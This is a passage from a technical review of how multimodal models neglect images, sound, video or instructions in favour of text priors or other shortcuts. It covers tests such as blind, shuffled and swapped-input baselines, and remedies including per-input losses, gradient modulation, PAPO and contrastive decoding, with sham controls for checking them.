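The researchers left the recording out instead of sending silence, because earlier work had found that silence can change a model's answers. They also cut each recording into two to five equal parts and tested each part alone. Of the questions that a model answered correctly only with sound, just 3% to 4% could not be answered from any single part. But this counts a question as answerable if any part led to a correct answer, so each part gives the model another chance to guess correctly, as each added model does when testers pool several.

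Average scores on parts of the recordings are safer to rely on. On MMAU's music questions, models scored 65.9% with the whole recording, 64.6% with half and 47.1% with none. On the speech questions, they scored 67.2%, 57.5% and 39.5%, so removing half the recording lowered scores much more for speech than for music.

A model's score can fall sharply without sound and still be high from text alone, so the audio can matter even when questions are guessable. On *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.5% to 38.1% without the recordings. The paper takes this drop as confirmation that the audio matters. But Gemini kept 63% of its score, which is within the range that Foo and colleagues treat as a sign of guessable questions.

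### Models that take text, images and sound

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 273 questions that came with images or video frames and a soundtrack. The table averages the models' published scores. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Input | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 73.8 |
| Silence in place of the sound | 68.1 |
| Blank frames in place of the images | 61.2 |
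| No text beyond the question and options | 57.5 |
| Text alone | 41.0 |

With text alone, the models scored 16 points above chance, about a third of their usual 49-point margin. Sound mattered least, though replacing it with silence may have had other effects on the models.

Kang and colleagues focus mainly on damaged input, which is common in practice, rather than missing input. They state that damaged images and damaged sound each did more harm than absent ones in all 14 models, but their individual scores don't support this for images. Noise was the most harmful of seven kinds of image damage, yet nine of the 14 models scored higher with the heaviest noise than with blank frames.

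The claim fits sound better. Twelve models scored lower when 70% of the soundtrack was muted than when all of it was. Human checkers had rejected more than half of the partly muted clips as impossible to interpret, so the two scores cover different sets of questions. But the remaining clips were probably easier, which should have raised the scores for partly muted sound.

Damage to two inputs can also interact. When the images were very noisy, all 14 models did better with 70% of the words missing than with 30% missing, by 2 points on average. Kang and colleagues suggest that visibly broken text may change how models use the remaining visual signal, but they did not test this.

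*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests which input a model prefers by making image, sound and text disagree. A sample might combine a picture of one animal, the sound of a second and a sentence naming a third, followed by a neutral question about which animal is involved. No input is more reliable than the others, so the best response is to point out the conflict.

Five models answered 2,000 such sets, each in four versions. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and version, the model most often followed the image. Following the sound alone was the least common of the three single-input preferences, also in 18 of the 20 combinations.

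In the four versions, the image was either a photograph or a written sentence shown as a picture, and the sound was either a real recording or a spoken sentence. With photographs, Gemma 4 E4B followed the sound in 0.9% of cases when it was a recording and 25.4% when it was speech. Piao and colleagues suspect this is because many audio encoders begin as speech recognisers. Anyone testing only with barks and meows would have concluded that Gemma almost never follows sound.

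The order of the inputs also mattered. When the claims in the image and the sound were both expressed in words, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the image 12.2% of the time if it came first and 44.0% if it came last. Gemma followed the image 75.9% of the time if it came first and 17.4% if it came in the middle. A tester therefore needs to try every order before concluding that a model favors one type of input.

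As with conflicting captions, these figures measure preference, not ability. A model's errors can also hint at which input it relies on, even when the inputs don't conflict. In *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked two models to name the emotion in 7,442 clips of actors, using the face, the voice or both. The models' errors with both inputs closely resembled their errors with the face alone. Gemma 3n, for instance, often defaulted to "neutral" when it had only the voice, but that tendency almost disappeared when it also had the face.

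### Video without time

A video question may need no frames, one frame, several frames in any order, or several frames in the right order. Running the model without the video detects only the first case. Two more baselines, a single frame and all the frames in random order, separate the other cases. The performance gap between the full video and a single frame measures what the additional frames add, and the gap between the full video and the shuffled frames measures what their order adds.

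Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran such tests on 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They could compare shuffled frames with the full video on 51 of them, where models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy after shuffling. Correcting for guessing lowers that figure only slightly. For example, a model that scored 60% on four-option questions with the full video would keep 93% of its advantage over guessing.

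One explanation, from *What Happens When* (2025), is that models infer the order from their knowledge of common events. A model that sees raw eggs in one frame and an omelette in another can use this language prior about time to tell which came first, without needing the frames' order.

Song and colleagues count a benchmark as broken if some shortcut comes within 5 points of a reference model's normal accuracy. By that rule, 35 of the 115 benchmarks broke without any frames being shown. The proportion rose from 19% for benchmarks released up to 2024 to 34% for those from 2025 and 2026, perhaps because makers now use language models to write or refine the questions. But a benchmark can also count as broken because it is too hard for the reference model. If that model scores 28% where chance is 25%, random guessing comes within 5 points. The researchers found that benchmarks which broke on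 their answer options alone were often too hard in this way.

Shuffling a video's frames may not remove all information about their order. Some models receive a written timestamp before each frame, and if the timestamps move with the frames, a model could in principle use them to restore the original order. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) therefore varies the timestamps separately from the frames.

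Some newer benchmarks resist these shortcuts. On DyBench, which scores questions in pairs, a model trained with the method in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored 58.1% with the full video, 13.2% with shuffled frames, 7.4% with one frame and 1.1% with text alone. Chance is 13.3%. GPT-5 scored 1.5% on *TimeBlind* (2026) without the video. Shuffled video is also an unfamiliar input, so part of the drop may come from the model being confused, but DyBench scores no better than chance still show that the shortcuts fail.

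*DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) used the same baselines to label individual questions. GPT-4o answered each question five times, with the options reordered, under four conditions: no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. It passed a condition only if all five answers were correct. With four options, a guesser would pass on about one question in a thousand, so this rule avoids the lucky guesses that affect tests on parts of a recording. The labels also depend on GPT-4o, since a stronger model might need less of the video.

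### Driving by the speedometer

A driving planner predicts where a car should go over the next few seconds. Besides camera images, it often receives the car's speed, acceleration and recent path, known as its ego status. For years the usual test compared the planner's path with the path a human driver took in a recording.

Cars mostly continue at their current speed and in their current direction. A car moving at 15 metres per second will usually be about 45 metres further on after three seconds, so a planner can come close to the driver's path from the speed alone. The car's motion also reflects what the driver saw. If the driver has begun to brake for a red light, a planner can infer the braking from the falling speed without detecting the light.

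Researchers showed in 2023 and 2024 that planners given only the ego status (the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration) could match camera-based planners on recorded drives. Moments that require vision, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, were too rare to affect the average much. A blind baseline for a planner should therefore remove the cameras but keep the other sensors. Evaluation has since moved towards simulators, where the planner's mistakes change what happens next, and towards recordings in which continuing as before would be wrong.

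### Robots that ignore their instructions

A robot policy takes in camera images, an instruction and often the arm's joint positions, and outputs movements. Much of the research uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four main suites of ten tasks each. Leading policies succeed on it more than 95% of the time.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that the policy OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one task suite with an empty instruction as with the real one. When they changed the instruction, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero and the policies tended to go for the original object. Not every policy was insensitive to wording, though. Rephrasing the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 81.5%, but the older OpenVLA's fell from 76.5% to 26.8%.

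LIBERO itself gives policies little reason to listen. For *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single frame, and it was left with very little uncertainty. In the notation used earlier for images and questions,

I(action; instruction | image) ≤ H(instruction | image).

The instruction can help predict the action only to the extent that the image doesn't already reveal the instruction. If the image always reveals it, the right side is zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction can reach the same training loss as one that uses it.

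LIBERO's Goal suite is an exception because several of its tasks share a scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With these commands, the policy π0 succeeded 43.4% of the time on the Object suite but only 2.2% on the Goal suite. Even 43.4% is far below π0's normal performance on LIBERO, so the generic command either deprived it of useful information or confused it.

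A swapped instruction is a better test because it is familiar and has a correct response. Xie and Alanwar swapped the instructions given to robot policies in two kinds of scene. A policy trained on scenes where only the instruction identified the task followed the swapped instruction in 97% of trials. A policy of the same design, trained on scenes where the layout identified the task, followed it in 0%. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene followed it in 98% of trials in the first kind and 0% in the second, so it could follow instructions but did so only where training had required it.

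Another policy, π0.5, obeyed the swapped instruction in 28% of the same trials and completed neither task in 42%. A tester who recorded only whether it obeyed would miss these failures. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) adds a useful control by comparing an instruction with a changed noun to a random sentence, while keeping the scene and the robot's starting position the same.

Robot policies can also ignore visual input. Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag that identified the task in every training frame, but the policy never learned to use it because the instruction alone was enough to fit the data. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026) described a similar problem, in which shortcuts from the instruction override visual grounding.

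Joint-position readings could displace vision, as a car's speed can, if a policy learns to replay a memorised movement. Fei and colleagues' results are at most suggestive of this. Starting the arm in a different pose cut π0's success from 94.2% to 6.6%, but it also changed the camera images. When the researchers blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, so joint readings alone were not enough. Separating the effects of the two inputs would require changing the readings without changing the images.

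### When the words contradict the face

Some models are designed to keep working when an input is missing, as when a video call has no picture. *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) examined one that uses words, voice and face to judge whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative. Its training hid different combinations of the three inputs at random, which is also a common remedy for models that neglect an input.

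With all inputs present, the model was right in 90% to 98% of the cases where the inputs agreed, depending on the dataset, but in only 17% to 59% of the cases where the words pointed the wrong way and the voice or face pointed the right way. When the researchers removed the words, the same model was right in 63% to 87% of those conflict cases. Some of that success comes from how they chose the cases, since the voice or face had to be clearly informative. Even so, the model could often interpret the voice or face that it overrode when the words were present.

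The researchers also collected 620 clips in which the words mislead, such as sarcastic remarks, and 280 in which a facial expression or gesture misleads and the words are right. Models without special training for the task solved 5.5% to 32.7% of the first group and 89.6% to 99.3% of the second. Adding a transcript to the silent video lowered three vision-language models' accuracy on the first group by 46 to 53 points. These clips don't show how often models fail in ordinary conversation, because the researchers kept only those whose transcripts misled most of a panel of text-only models.

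A high score on the misleading words would not have proved that a model used the face or voice. A text-only model with every answer reversed scored 94.4% on the first group and 0.7% on the second. Choosing rare answers can raise scores on VQA-CP in the same way, so a conflict test also needs matched items on which the favoured input is right.

In these cases the neglected input was either predictable from another input or probably harder to learn from. The scene predicted the robot's instruction, and the driver's earlier reactions predicted much of what the cameras would have added. Wang and colleagues suspect that faces and voices were at a disadvantage because the language model had already been trained on text and because the words in the datasets carried most of the information about sentiment. Removing the favoured input helps to show whether a model learned anything from the neglected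 one. The sentiment model did better on conflict cases when the words were removed, so it had learned something from faces and voices, while Xie and Alanwar's policy had learned nothing from its visual tag.

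## Making a model learn from the neglected input

A model neglects an input mainly because it can reduce its training error without using that input. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the training data or how the model learns from them. They can also try to correct a trained model, either through further training or by intervening when it answers. Most of these remedies have raised benchmark scores, but later experiments got the same gains for some remedies from a sham version that could not have improved the model's use of the neglected input.

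### Changing the training data

The most direct approach is to make the favoured input a worse guide to the answer. If half the bananas in the training pictures are green, a model that always answers "yellow" is wrong about half of them, and it can improve only by learning from the pictures. Balanced pairs of photographs, as in VQA v2, have this effect, but people have to find them.

Another method, which requires no new data, is to sample the existing examples so that rare answers come up as often as common ones. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports that balancing the answers within each question type raised accuracy from 38.5% to 42.1% on VQA-CP, a dataset where the common answers differ between training and test. All of the gain came from yes/no questions. On questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 40.4%, perhaps because the network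 was trained repeatedly on the same few rare examples.

Developers can also delete the words that reveal the answer. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *UniMod* before training a model to detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina and doctors' notes. The word "glaucoma" appeared in 98.6% of the notes, so they deleted the names of the disease, its drugs and its operations. In a second dataset, of chest X-rays and radiology reports, they deleted every sentence that mentioned fluid around the lungs, the condition the model had to detect.

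The text was still the easier input. A model trained only on the cleaned X-ray reports reached an AUC of 0.961, and one trained only on the X-rays reached 0.909. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.) Some of that advantage is legitimate, because a radiologist's description of the rest of the X-ray is evidence about the patient.

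### A separate loss for each input

Even if the text stays easier, developers can require the model to answer from each input on its own. UniMod, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, adds two losses to the usual one:

L = L_both + L_image + L_text.

L_both is the model's error when it uses both inputs. L_image and L_text are its errors when it predicts from the image vectors alone and from the text vectors alone. However well the text predicts the diagnosis, L_image stays high until the image part of the model improves. UniMod also keeps the two sets of vectors separate until the final prediction, because L_text would be meaningless if the text vectors already contained information from the image. Further terms pull each patient's image and text vectors closer together, and do the same for the vectors of patients with the same diagnosis.

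Developers can monitor these losses even in a model that doesn't train on them. In one model trained only on the combined loss, that loss fell to 0.026 while the image loss was still 0.774. About half the patients had the disease, so a model that gave every patient a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.693 (ln 2). The image branch did worse than that, which developers couldn't have seen from the combined loss alone.

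The combined loss also poorly predicted how well the whole model would do on new patients. The table gives AUCs for glaucoma.

| Model | Both inputs | Without the image | Without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 0.716 | 0.703 | 0.627 |
| UniMod | 0.850 | 0.813 | 0.736 |
| Models that trained on one input only | – | 0.814 | 0.734 |

If the ordinary model had relied only on the text, it should have matched the text-only model's 0.814. It did much worse, so it had probably also memorised training examples. UniMod's combined training loss was far higher, at 0.415, yet it did about as well from each input as a model trained on that input alone, and better with both.

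It is therefore safer to measure each input's loss on held-out examples and compare it with the loss of a model trained on that input alone. Training a new classifier on top of each frozen branch gives a fairer measurement than using the model's own output, because a model that learned only from the combined loss was never trained to predict from a single branch.

A separate loss for each input suits this task because the question never changes, and a retinal image contains evidence about glaucoma with or without text. In visual question answering, the image alone predicts very little about the answer, so an image-only loss would mostly teach the encoder which answers tend to go with which kinds of image. In the exclusive-or case, neither single-input loss could fall below the chance level.

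### Holding back the faster input

Other methods adjust how quickly the network learns from each input. Gradient blending uses a separate loss for each input but gives less weight to the loss of an input whose part of the network is overfitting. On-the-fly gradient modulation (OGM) uses only the combined loss and shrinks the updates for whichever input currently contributes more to correct predictions.

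Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, propose a variant called InfoReg, which acts only while the network is learning fastest, usually early in training. An ordinary update subtracts ηg from each weight w, where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss. InfoReg adds a penalty for the leading input, which changes the update to

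w ← w − η[g + α(w − w₀)],

where w₀ is the value of the weight at the end of the previous pass through the training data. The extra term pulls the weight back towards w₀. If ηα is 0.01, for example, each step undoes 1% of the distance that the weight has moved during the current pass. The pull gets stronger as the lead grows:

α = exp(β tanh Δ),

where Δ is the size of the lead and β is a constant that the developer chooses. (The published formula for Δ appears to have the wrong sign, because it uses a score that is higher for the input that is doing worse.)

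The table shows results on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions. The last two columns give the accuracy from each input alone after joint training.

| Training method | Both inputs (%) | Sound alone (%) | Video alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined loss | 66.6 | 59.0 | 35.1 |
| Combined loss, OGM | 68.7 | 56.8 | 39.5 |
| Combined loss, InfoReg | 71.9 | 60.0 | 49.7 |
| Combined and separate losses | 70.8 | 60.5 | 55.2 |
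| Gradient blending | 69.1 | 60.1 | 51.3 |
| Combined and separate losses, InfoReg | 75.7 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

Doubling the length of ordinary training raised accuracy from video alone by only 0.3 points, from 35.1% to 35.4%, so the network was not just slow to learn from the video. Adding the separate losses helped the video branch more than using OGM or InfoReg without those losses. Gradient blending did worse than simply adding the losses. OGM lowered the sound branch's accuracy by two points, which is the risk of holding back the better input.

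The rankings in such tables come from the researchers who designed the winning method. In the glaucoma study, gradient blending and a version of OGM reached AUCs of 0.837 and 0.835, not far below UniMod's 0.850. On the X-rays, they reached 0.919 and 0.918, well below the 0.961 of a model that used no X-rays.

Developers can also train the neglected input's encoder before joint training. In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the sound and video encoders separately on CREMA-D before joining them. They gave the sound encoder five passes through the data. When they increased the video encoder's passes from 1 to 100, the joint network's final accuracy rose from 60.1% to 81.3%.

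They also extend the proof in *Modality Competition* to this case. With K classes, competition leaves an error of at least order 1/K on new examples, and a suitable head start reduces it to order 1/K². But if the head start is too long, the network neglects the other input instead. Their method therefore pauses whichever encoder is ahead, and starts joint training when an estimate of the synergistic information between the inputs peaks.

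Input dropout is a simpler method that hides one input at random during training. When the text is hidden, the image part of the model receives the full error. This prepares the model for missing inputs, but when both are present, the model can still get the answer from the text. The sentiment model in *Words Speak Louder?* had this kind of training and was still often wrong when the words were misleading.

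### Learning less from what the question predicts

Around 2019, researchers tried to correct visual question answering with a second model that saw only the question. RUBi trains such a question-only branch alongside the main network. For each possible answer, the branch produces a number between 0 and 1, and RUBi multiplies the main network's score by it before calculating the loss:

adjusted score = score from question and image × number from question alone.

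When the question is about the colour of a banana, the branch favours "yellow". In the paper's example, if the banana is yellow, the adjustment raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main network learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the adjustment makes the correct answer less likely and raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. The network therefore learns more from bananas whose colour can't be predicted from the question. The developers discard the branch after training.

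*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) describes a successor method that learns how much weight to give the second model on each example. Training could reduce that weight to near zero, which would remove the correction. To prevent this, the method adds a penalty that grows as the second model's contribution becomes more evenly spread over the answers.

RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.5% to 47.1%. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.9% to 68.7%, but accuracy on the "other" questions stayed at 43.2%. Teney and colleagues recommend judging such methods on the "other" questions, so these results are weak evidence that the network made better use of the images.

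### Training on the wrong regions

Two further methods, HINT and SCR, trained a network to make its answers more sensitive to the parts of a picture that people had judged relevant to the question. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose by 8 to 10 points. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions.

| Regions used in training | HINT, accuracy (%) | SCR, accuracy (%) |
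|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions that people considered relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

A network can't learn where the evidence is from regions that change at random on every pass. The researchers then dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying this penalty to just 1% of the training examples gave 48.9%.

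They suggest that all these methods work by making the network fit its training data less closely, so that it gives common answers less often. HINT's accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On the ordinary VQA v2 dataset, where the common answers remain common, its accuracy on new questions fell from 64.4% to 61.3%.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that these methods have not been tested fairly, because the visual information needed to answer many of the questions properly is missing. In GQA's training data, for instance, relevant objects are usually identified by matching positions, and more than half of the objects labeled relevant this way are irrelevant. Faulty labels could explain why the correct regions added so little, but not why random regions helped just as much.

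### Rewarding dependence on the image

Developers often train a VLM further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the image.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, add a reward for depending on the image. Their method, PAPO, covers a random 60% of the image patches and compares the probabilities of the model's own answer with and without the covering. In simplified form, training maximises

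reward for correct answers + γ × KL(answer given the full image ‖ answer given the covered image),

where KL is the same divergence as in the Visual Sensitivity Index, and γ sets the weight of the new term.

Across nine sets of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 58.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 61.7% after PAPO. About three fifths of that gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The paper's largest average gain, about 8 points, was measured against a model whose ordinary training had collapsed in its later stages. The researchers also sorted errors by hand and reported 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO.

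The new term has no upper limit and rewards any difference between the two sets of probabilities, so a model can increase it without reading images any better. When the researchers raised γ from 0.02 to 0.04, training of the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed and its average accuracy fell to 34.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02 and began to insert unrelated words into its reasoning. Adding a penalty for spreading probabilities too widely prevented the collapse at 0.02 but not at 0.04.

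Covering the whole image worked less well than covering 60% of it. The researchers suggest that comparing against a completely black image rewards the model for attending to the picture regardless of its content. PAPO also applies the term to questions that need no image, but it did about as well as ordinary training, or better, on a text-only test with random-noise images added.

Preference tuning can use a similar comparison. A developer edits a picture so that the correct answer changes, then trains the model to give the original answer a higher probability with the original picture than with the edited one. Unlike PAPO's term, this comparison specifies which way the answer's probability should change. However, the model may learn to detect traces of editing instead of the change itself.

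Reinforcement learning without a special reward can also raise scores on questions written to require the image. Singla and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on each of the four kinds of question in their benchmark, leaving the image encoder unchanged. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 27 points. On about 200 questions from sources outside the benchmark, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%.

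They conclude that training can remove some of a model's reliance on textual priors. However, the training rewarded only correct answers in the right format, so better formatting or reasoning could explain part of the gain. Each test on the benchmark's own questions also had just 100 items. Ye and colleagues' model improved on real images after training on grey squares, so a higher score with images need not come from learning to read them. Testing the trained copies with swapped images would show whether their answers depend more on the picture.

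### Medical models trained with and without images

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran this kind of test on three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original model, one trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions without images, and one trained the same way on questions with images. They used 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and paired each question in turn with its own image, a grey square and a random image from the same benchmark. These are the results for VQA-RAD.

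| Model | Correct image (%) | Grey square (%) | Random image (%) | Answers changed by the random image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 44 | 45 | 43 |
| Trained on text only | 63 | 51 | 49 | 42 |
| Trained on images and text | 63 | 44 | 46 | 29 |

The two trained models have the same accuracy, but the one trained on text alone kept more of it without the image. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes a case in which both models were asked whether the liver was normal, but were given a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal scan. The model trained with images declined to answer. The text-only model wrote in its reasoning that a chest X-ray was unsuitable, but still described a normal liver.

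Zafar and colleagues' results on VQA-RAD suggest that reinforcement learning with images did not weaken visual grounding, although they conclude that it did because a random image changed only 29% of the trained model's answers. Some of the random images must have had the same correct answer as the images they replaced, so many answers should have stayed the same. With random images, the trained model changed fewer answers than the original model but lost more accuracy (17 points against 9), so its changes seem to have depended more on what the images showed.

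Their conclusion has better support on PMC-VQA, the benchmark whose training questions this model had learned from. With the correct images, its accuracy was 57%, against 50% for the original model. With grey squares, it was 48% against 29%. The advantage of having the image therefore fell from 21 points to 9, because the model had mostly learned to guess without it.

With 100 questions per benchmark, differences of several points could easily be due to chance. The two trained models also learned from different question sets, so the images may not be the only reason their scores differ.

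### Correcting answers as the model writes them

Contrastive decoding requires no training. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image and once with a distorted copy, and the method subtracts one set of scores from the other:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the image − α × score with the distorted image.

Suppose a picture shows a green banana, and the scores are 3.0 for "yellow" and 2.5 for "green". Adding heavy noise to the picture changes them to 3.2 and 0.5. If α is 1, the adjusted scores are 2.8 for "yellow" and 4.5 for "green", so the model correctly answers "green". As a safeguard, the method first rules out any word whose probability is less than a set fraction, often a tenth, of the most likely word's.

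The example works because the distorted picture leaves the model relying on its language prior. On POPE's yes/no questions, however, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly answered "no" when the picture was noisy, so subtracting those scores pushed its answers towards "yes".

Before contrastive decoding pushed it toward "yes", the model gave that answer to only 39.2% of the questions on one part of POPE, although "yes" was correct for half. The push raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" to 54.0% of the questions, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. A sham method that turned every close decision into a "yes" scored 89.6% on the first part, higher than contrastive decoding.

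The safeguard accounts for other gains. Many studies compared contrastive decoding with a model that picked each word at random according to its probability. If such a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, it will answer "yes" about one time in eleven. The safeguard rules out "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. Always choosing the most likely word would also rule out "yes", without a distorted image.

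*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in captions. The table gives the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture.

| How LLaVA-1.5-7B chose its words | Captions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 57.4 |
| Contrastive decoding with a noisy image | 57.2 |
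| Random numbers in place of the subtraction, with the safeguard | 51.4 |
| Always the most likely word | 50.0 |

Always choosing the most likely word was also best for two newer models. Bendre and colleagues then found that the subtraction pushed LLaVA-1.5-7B further towards "yes" in 96.5% of the POPE questions where it had wrongly reported an object. They ran this part of the analysis on only that model.

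A system can also compare the model's answers with and without the image before it replies, and flag the reply if they match. This can catch replies that the image may not have affected, but it also flags many correct ones. If the expected answer is right for 87% of questions, a model that read every image correctly would still give the same answer without the image up to 87% of the time. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing which replies a person should check than for rejecting replies automatically.

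### Checking that a remedy worked

A remedy that only discourages the expected answer will appear to work on a test where that answer is usually wrong. Suppose a model reads half the images in a yes/no test correctly and otherwise gives the expected answer, which is right 80% of the time in ordinary data and 20% of the time in a dataset like VQA-CP. The table compares three possible effects of a remedy, using the earlier formulas for single items and balanced pairs.

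| Effect of the remedy | Ordinary data (%) | Changed answers (%) | Balanced pairs, both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| The model gives the opposite of the expected answer when it fails to read the image | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| The model guesses at random when it fails to read the image | 75 | 75 | 56 |
| The model reads 80% of the images | 96 | 84 | 80 |

A model that learns to give the opposite answer gets the best score on the changed data but no gain on pairs. All three scores improve only if the model reads the neglected input better. The scores should all come from the same trained model, with its settings chosen on separate data. Yin and colleagues also recommend reporting how many correct answers a remedy turns into wrong ones.

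Some image swaps should use a replacement with the same label, as in the chest X-ray audit. The test should also include images from a new source, such as another hospital, in case the model has switched from relying on a cue in the text to relying on one in the images.

Finally, the remedy needs a sham version for comparison. Shrestha and colleagues used random regions, and Bendre and colleagues used random numbers. For reinforcement learning, a second copy of the model can train on the same questions with grey squares instead of images. If the sham version does as well as the real one, the gain did not come from what the remedy was supposed to teach.
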